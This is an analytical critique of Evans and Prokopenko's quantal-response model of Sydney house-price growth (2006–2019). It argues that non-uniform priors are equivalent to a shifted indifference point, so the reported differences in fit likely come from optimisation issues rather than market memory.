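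The data cover Greater Sydney from 2006 to 2019. Evans and Prokopenko took a rolling median of house prices in each area, calculated its quarterly growth, and fitted a separate curve to each year. Evans, Glavatskiy and colleagues had already simulated this market in *The impact of social influence in Australian real-estate* (2020), using individual buyers and sellers who follow trends and fear missing out. Evans and Prokopenko wanted a firmer theoretical basis for the decisions in that simulation. But the two models make nearly opposite assumptions, since trend followers in the simulation buy where prices are rising fast and buyers in the QRSE avoid those places.

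They compared five priors: uniform, the previous year's shares, the mean of all earlier years' shares and, for illustration, two extreme priors that put 99 per cent on buying or on selling. The table gives the log-likelihood for seven of the years, where higher is better. The numbers are positive because growth rates are small fractions, so their probability densities are well above one. In each of these years the best fit captures between 91 and 98 per cent of the information, but in 2012 the extreme priors capture only 6 and 8 per cent.

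| Year | Uniform | Previous | Mean | Extreme buy | Extreme sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1082 | 1082 | 1082 | 885 | 1005 |
| 2008 | 998 | 905 | 998 | 998 | 998 |
| 2012 | 1067 | 1067 | 1067 | 162 | 142 |
| 2014 | 938 | 851 | 938 | 875 | 938 |
| 2015 | 860 | 860 | 860 | 33 | 808 |
| 2016 | 873 | 932 | 908 | 817 | 932 |
| 2018 | 989 | 932 | 933 | 955 | 998 |

Evans and Prokopenko say they were not looking for the best prior, but they expected non-uniform priors to do better in crises, when conditions vary more across the market, and they point to 2016 as an example. The table gives little support for this expectation. Average growth was lowest in 2008, and the uniform prior did as well as any other that year. In 2018, when prices were also falling, the uniform prior beat both priors built from earlier years.

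### Their account of the 2015 peak

In Evans and Prokopenko's estimates, T tends to be highest in years of fast growth, such as 2015. They suggest that people pay less attention to market conditions when prices are rising. With the previous year's shares as the prior, T climbs in the years up to 2015, which they interpret as people relying increasingly on beliefs formed in good years. When the market turned in 2016, T fell, because those beliefs became misleading and people had to look at current conditions again.

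They explain μ, which they treat as the growth rate people expect, in a similar way. From 2013 to 2015 it is higher under the previous-year prior than under the uniform one, which they say is because expectations were building on earlier gains. Under the previous-year prior it then declines steadily until 2017. Under the uniform prior μ is higher in 2016 than at the 2015 peak, which they attribute to agents having no memory of the year before. They conclude that accumulated beliefs may cause market collapses.

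### A prior and an indifference point do the same job

With two actions, the odds of selling are

$$\frac{f[\text{sell} \mid x]}{f[\text{buy} \mid x]} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{2(x-\mu)/T} = e^{2(x-\mu^*)/T}, \qquad \mu^* = \mu - \frac{T}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so a prior of p with an indifference point of μ gives exactly the same behaviour as a uniform prior with an indifference point of μ*. (With the payoffs used for the market model earlier, where the difference is x − μ, the shift is T ln(p/(1 − p)).) If people have a prior of 0.8 on selling, μ is 3 per cent and T is 2 percentage points, then μ* is 1.6 per cent. Someone with no inclination either way who was indifferent at 1.6 per cent would make the same choices at every growth rate.

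The distribution of growth rates depends on behaviour only through H(x) and the gap between the two probabilities, and both are unchanged. Changing only μ therefore lets every prior strictly between zero and one produce the same set of curves, with the same T, γ, κ and inferred share of sellers. So the best possible fit in a given year should be the same for all five priors, including the extreme ones.

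Evans and Prokopenko partly acknowledge this. They write that for any prior, some μ gives the same decisions under a uniform prior, but they don't apply this to their results. In the published review record, one reviewer asked how the prior differed from μ. Evans and Prokopenko answered that an adjusted μ can behave like a prior, but that people have the prior before they process any information, while μ comes out of the inference. The other reviewer asked why anyone should use a non-uniform prior if a uniform one fits no worse. Evans and Prokopenko replied with the argument about crises, which the equivalence rules out for two actions.

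### Where the differences in fit come from

If the five priors have the same best fit, the differences in the table must come from how the researchers searched for it or from limits on the parameters. The only limit the paper mentions is that T is at least zero, and its appendices give no other bounds and no starting values. The explanation below is therefore inferred from the table.

In 2008 the uniform prior and both extreme priors reach 998, but the previous-year prior reaches only 905. A limit on μ is very unlikely to explain this, because the μ needed to match a given curve rises steadily with the prior on selling. If it was within bounds for priors of 1 and 99 per cent, it was within bounds for anything in between. The same argument applies to 2014, when the previous-year prior leaned strongly towards selling and so presumably lay between the uniform and extreme sell priors. Both of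 those reach 938, while the previous-year prior reaches 851. In both years the search probably stopped too early.

The extreme priors' worst failures, in 2012 and 2015, could have the same cause. Suppose a search starts with μ at zero, T at 5 percentage points and a prior of 99 per cent on selling. The probability of selling is then 0.93 at a growth rate of −5 per cent and 0.999 at 5 per cent. Because nearly everyone sells at every growth rate in the data, the competition term pushes the curve in only one direction, and small changes in the parameters don't produce a peak. Evans and Prokopenko attribute the 2012 failure to the lack of a suitable T, but at any T, raising μ by 2.3T would have offset the prior completely.

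The paper does say that priors may help the optimisation by giving it a different starting configuration. This fits 2016, when the previous-year prior beat the uniform prior by 59 units of log-likelihood. The extreme sell prior, which contains no memory, did just as well that year, and it has the best fit, alone or tied, in six of the 14 years. A careful analyst would take the parameters from the best of these fits, convert μ with the formula above, and use them to restart the search for the uniform prior.

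### What remains of the account

The differences in μ between priors follow largely from the formula. When the previous year's shares lean towards selling, μ has to be higher than under a uniform prior to produce the same curve. This would happen after any year of fast growth, because the model infers many sellers when growth is high. The rise in μ that Evans and Prokopenko interpret as growing optimism may therefore only offset the prior they put in. In 2014 the extreme sell prior has a μ of 10 per cent and the same fit as the uniform prior. If T was 3 percentage points, the equivalent μ under a uniform prior would be 3.1 per cent.

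The paper also says the previous-year prior got the sign of growth right in 2008, because its μ was negative in a year of falling prices. But that estimate comes from a fit that captured 78 per cent of the information, while the other four priors each captured 95 per cent. The high μ for 2016 under the uniform prior also comes from a poor fit, since a much better curve existed. The rise in T before 2015 includes the estimate from the poor 2014 fit.

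The inferred share of sellers should not depend on the prior either, so the smoother year-to-year shares under the previous-year prior are not evidence that the market has memory. Neither is the finding that priors preserve the pattern of selling when several years are pooled into one period.

The explanation itself also has a problem, because the predisposition that agents carry over from a boom is to sell, and in this model selling slows price growth. That predisposition would dampen the next year's boom, whereas trend-following buyers would prolong it.

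The reversal in 2016 was brief, too. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Residential Property Price Indexes* (2016) shows Sydney prices rising 8.9 per cent in the June quarter of 2015 and 3.1 per cent in the September quarter, then falling 1.6 per cent in the December quarter. They fell again in the March quarter of 2016 but ended that year 10.3 per cent higher, according to the Bureau's *Residential Property Price Indexes* (2017). A rolling median lags behind current prices, so the dip may look longer in Evans and Prokopenko's data. The sustained fall began in the September quarter of 2017, according to the Bureau's *Property prices fall 2.4% in the December quarter 2018* (2019). If memory mattered most in reversals, the previous-year prior should have had its advantage in 2017 and 2018, but it tied with the uniform prior in 2017 and did worse in 2018.

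### What a prior can still add

The same behaviour can have different explanations, depending on the agent's prior. Suppose someone sells with probability 0.73 at some growth rate. The relative entropy of that choice is 0.11 if their prior was 0.5, but only 0.014 if it was 0.8. They processed about eight times as much information in the first case, although an observer would see the same behaviour in both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how attentive people are, but the modeller needs outside evidence to tell which prior is right.

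Outside evidence can also make the prior affect the fit. Evans and Prokopenko treat T as a free parameter, which they distinguish from fixing the limit on relative entropy using observations of how people behave. Under a fixed limit, moving the prior changes which choices people can reach. Fixing μ from a survey of expected price growth would have a similar effect, because μ could no longer offset the prior.

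With three actions, μ can absorb the tilt between buying and selling but not the prior weight on holding, so the model makes a new prediction about how many people do nothing. Growth rates alone would be a weak test of that prediction. With priors of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for buying, holding and selling, T = γ = 1 and no skew, the curve's heights at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the centre are 0.54, 0.14 and 0.009 relative to its peak. The two-action curve worked out earlier has heights of 0.56, 0.16 and 0.012, although nobody holds in that market and half the people hold at μ in this one. Counts of listings and sales as a share of all homes would easily distinguish the two models.

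### Data that would separate belief from expectation

Recorded decisions are needed to measure the prior's effect, but they are not enough. An analyst who knew the growth rate and the choice of every buyer and seller in one market could estimate T and the point of indifference μ*, but would still not know how much of μ* came from the prior.

To separate μ from the prior, the analyst needs to observe the same people, or similar ones, making decisions at different values of T. μ* is a straight line in T whose value at T = 0 is μ and whose slope gives the prior. If people were indifferent at 2.3 per cent growth when T was 1 percentage point, and at 1.6 per cent when T was 2, then μ would be 3 per cent and the prior probability of selling would be 0.8. A change in how easily people can look up local prices might provide this variation, as long as it didn't also change what they expected or what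 they were used to doing.

An experiment could create the variation by giving some owners free figures on price growth and asking all owners what growth they expect and whether they plan to sell. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes a difficulty with this design, using the example of an owner whose list price depends on a belief about the home's market value. People whose actions depend heavily on a belief have more reason to acquire information beforehand, so their beliefs are more precise and new information changes them less. The experiment would therefore change expectations least among the people whose decisions depend on them most, and the average response would be a poor guide to everyone else in the market.

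Rolling priors would also be more informative if they used the observed shares of buyers and sellers. Evans and Prokopenko mention an adaptive rule that uses these shares to correct the prior each year, but they did not have the shares for Sydney. With a positive adjustment rate, their printed formula moves the prior away from the observed shares, so a modeller should reverse the sign of the correction. A prior built this way would come from evidence outside the fitted curve, and the analyst could then check whether the corresponding μ matched people's stated expectations.
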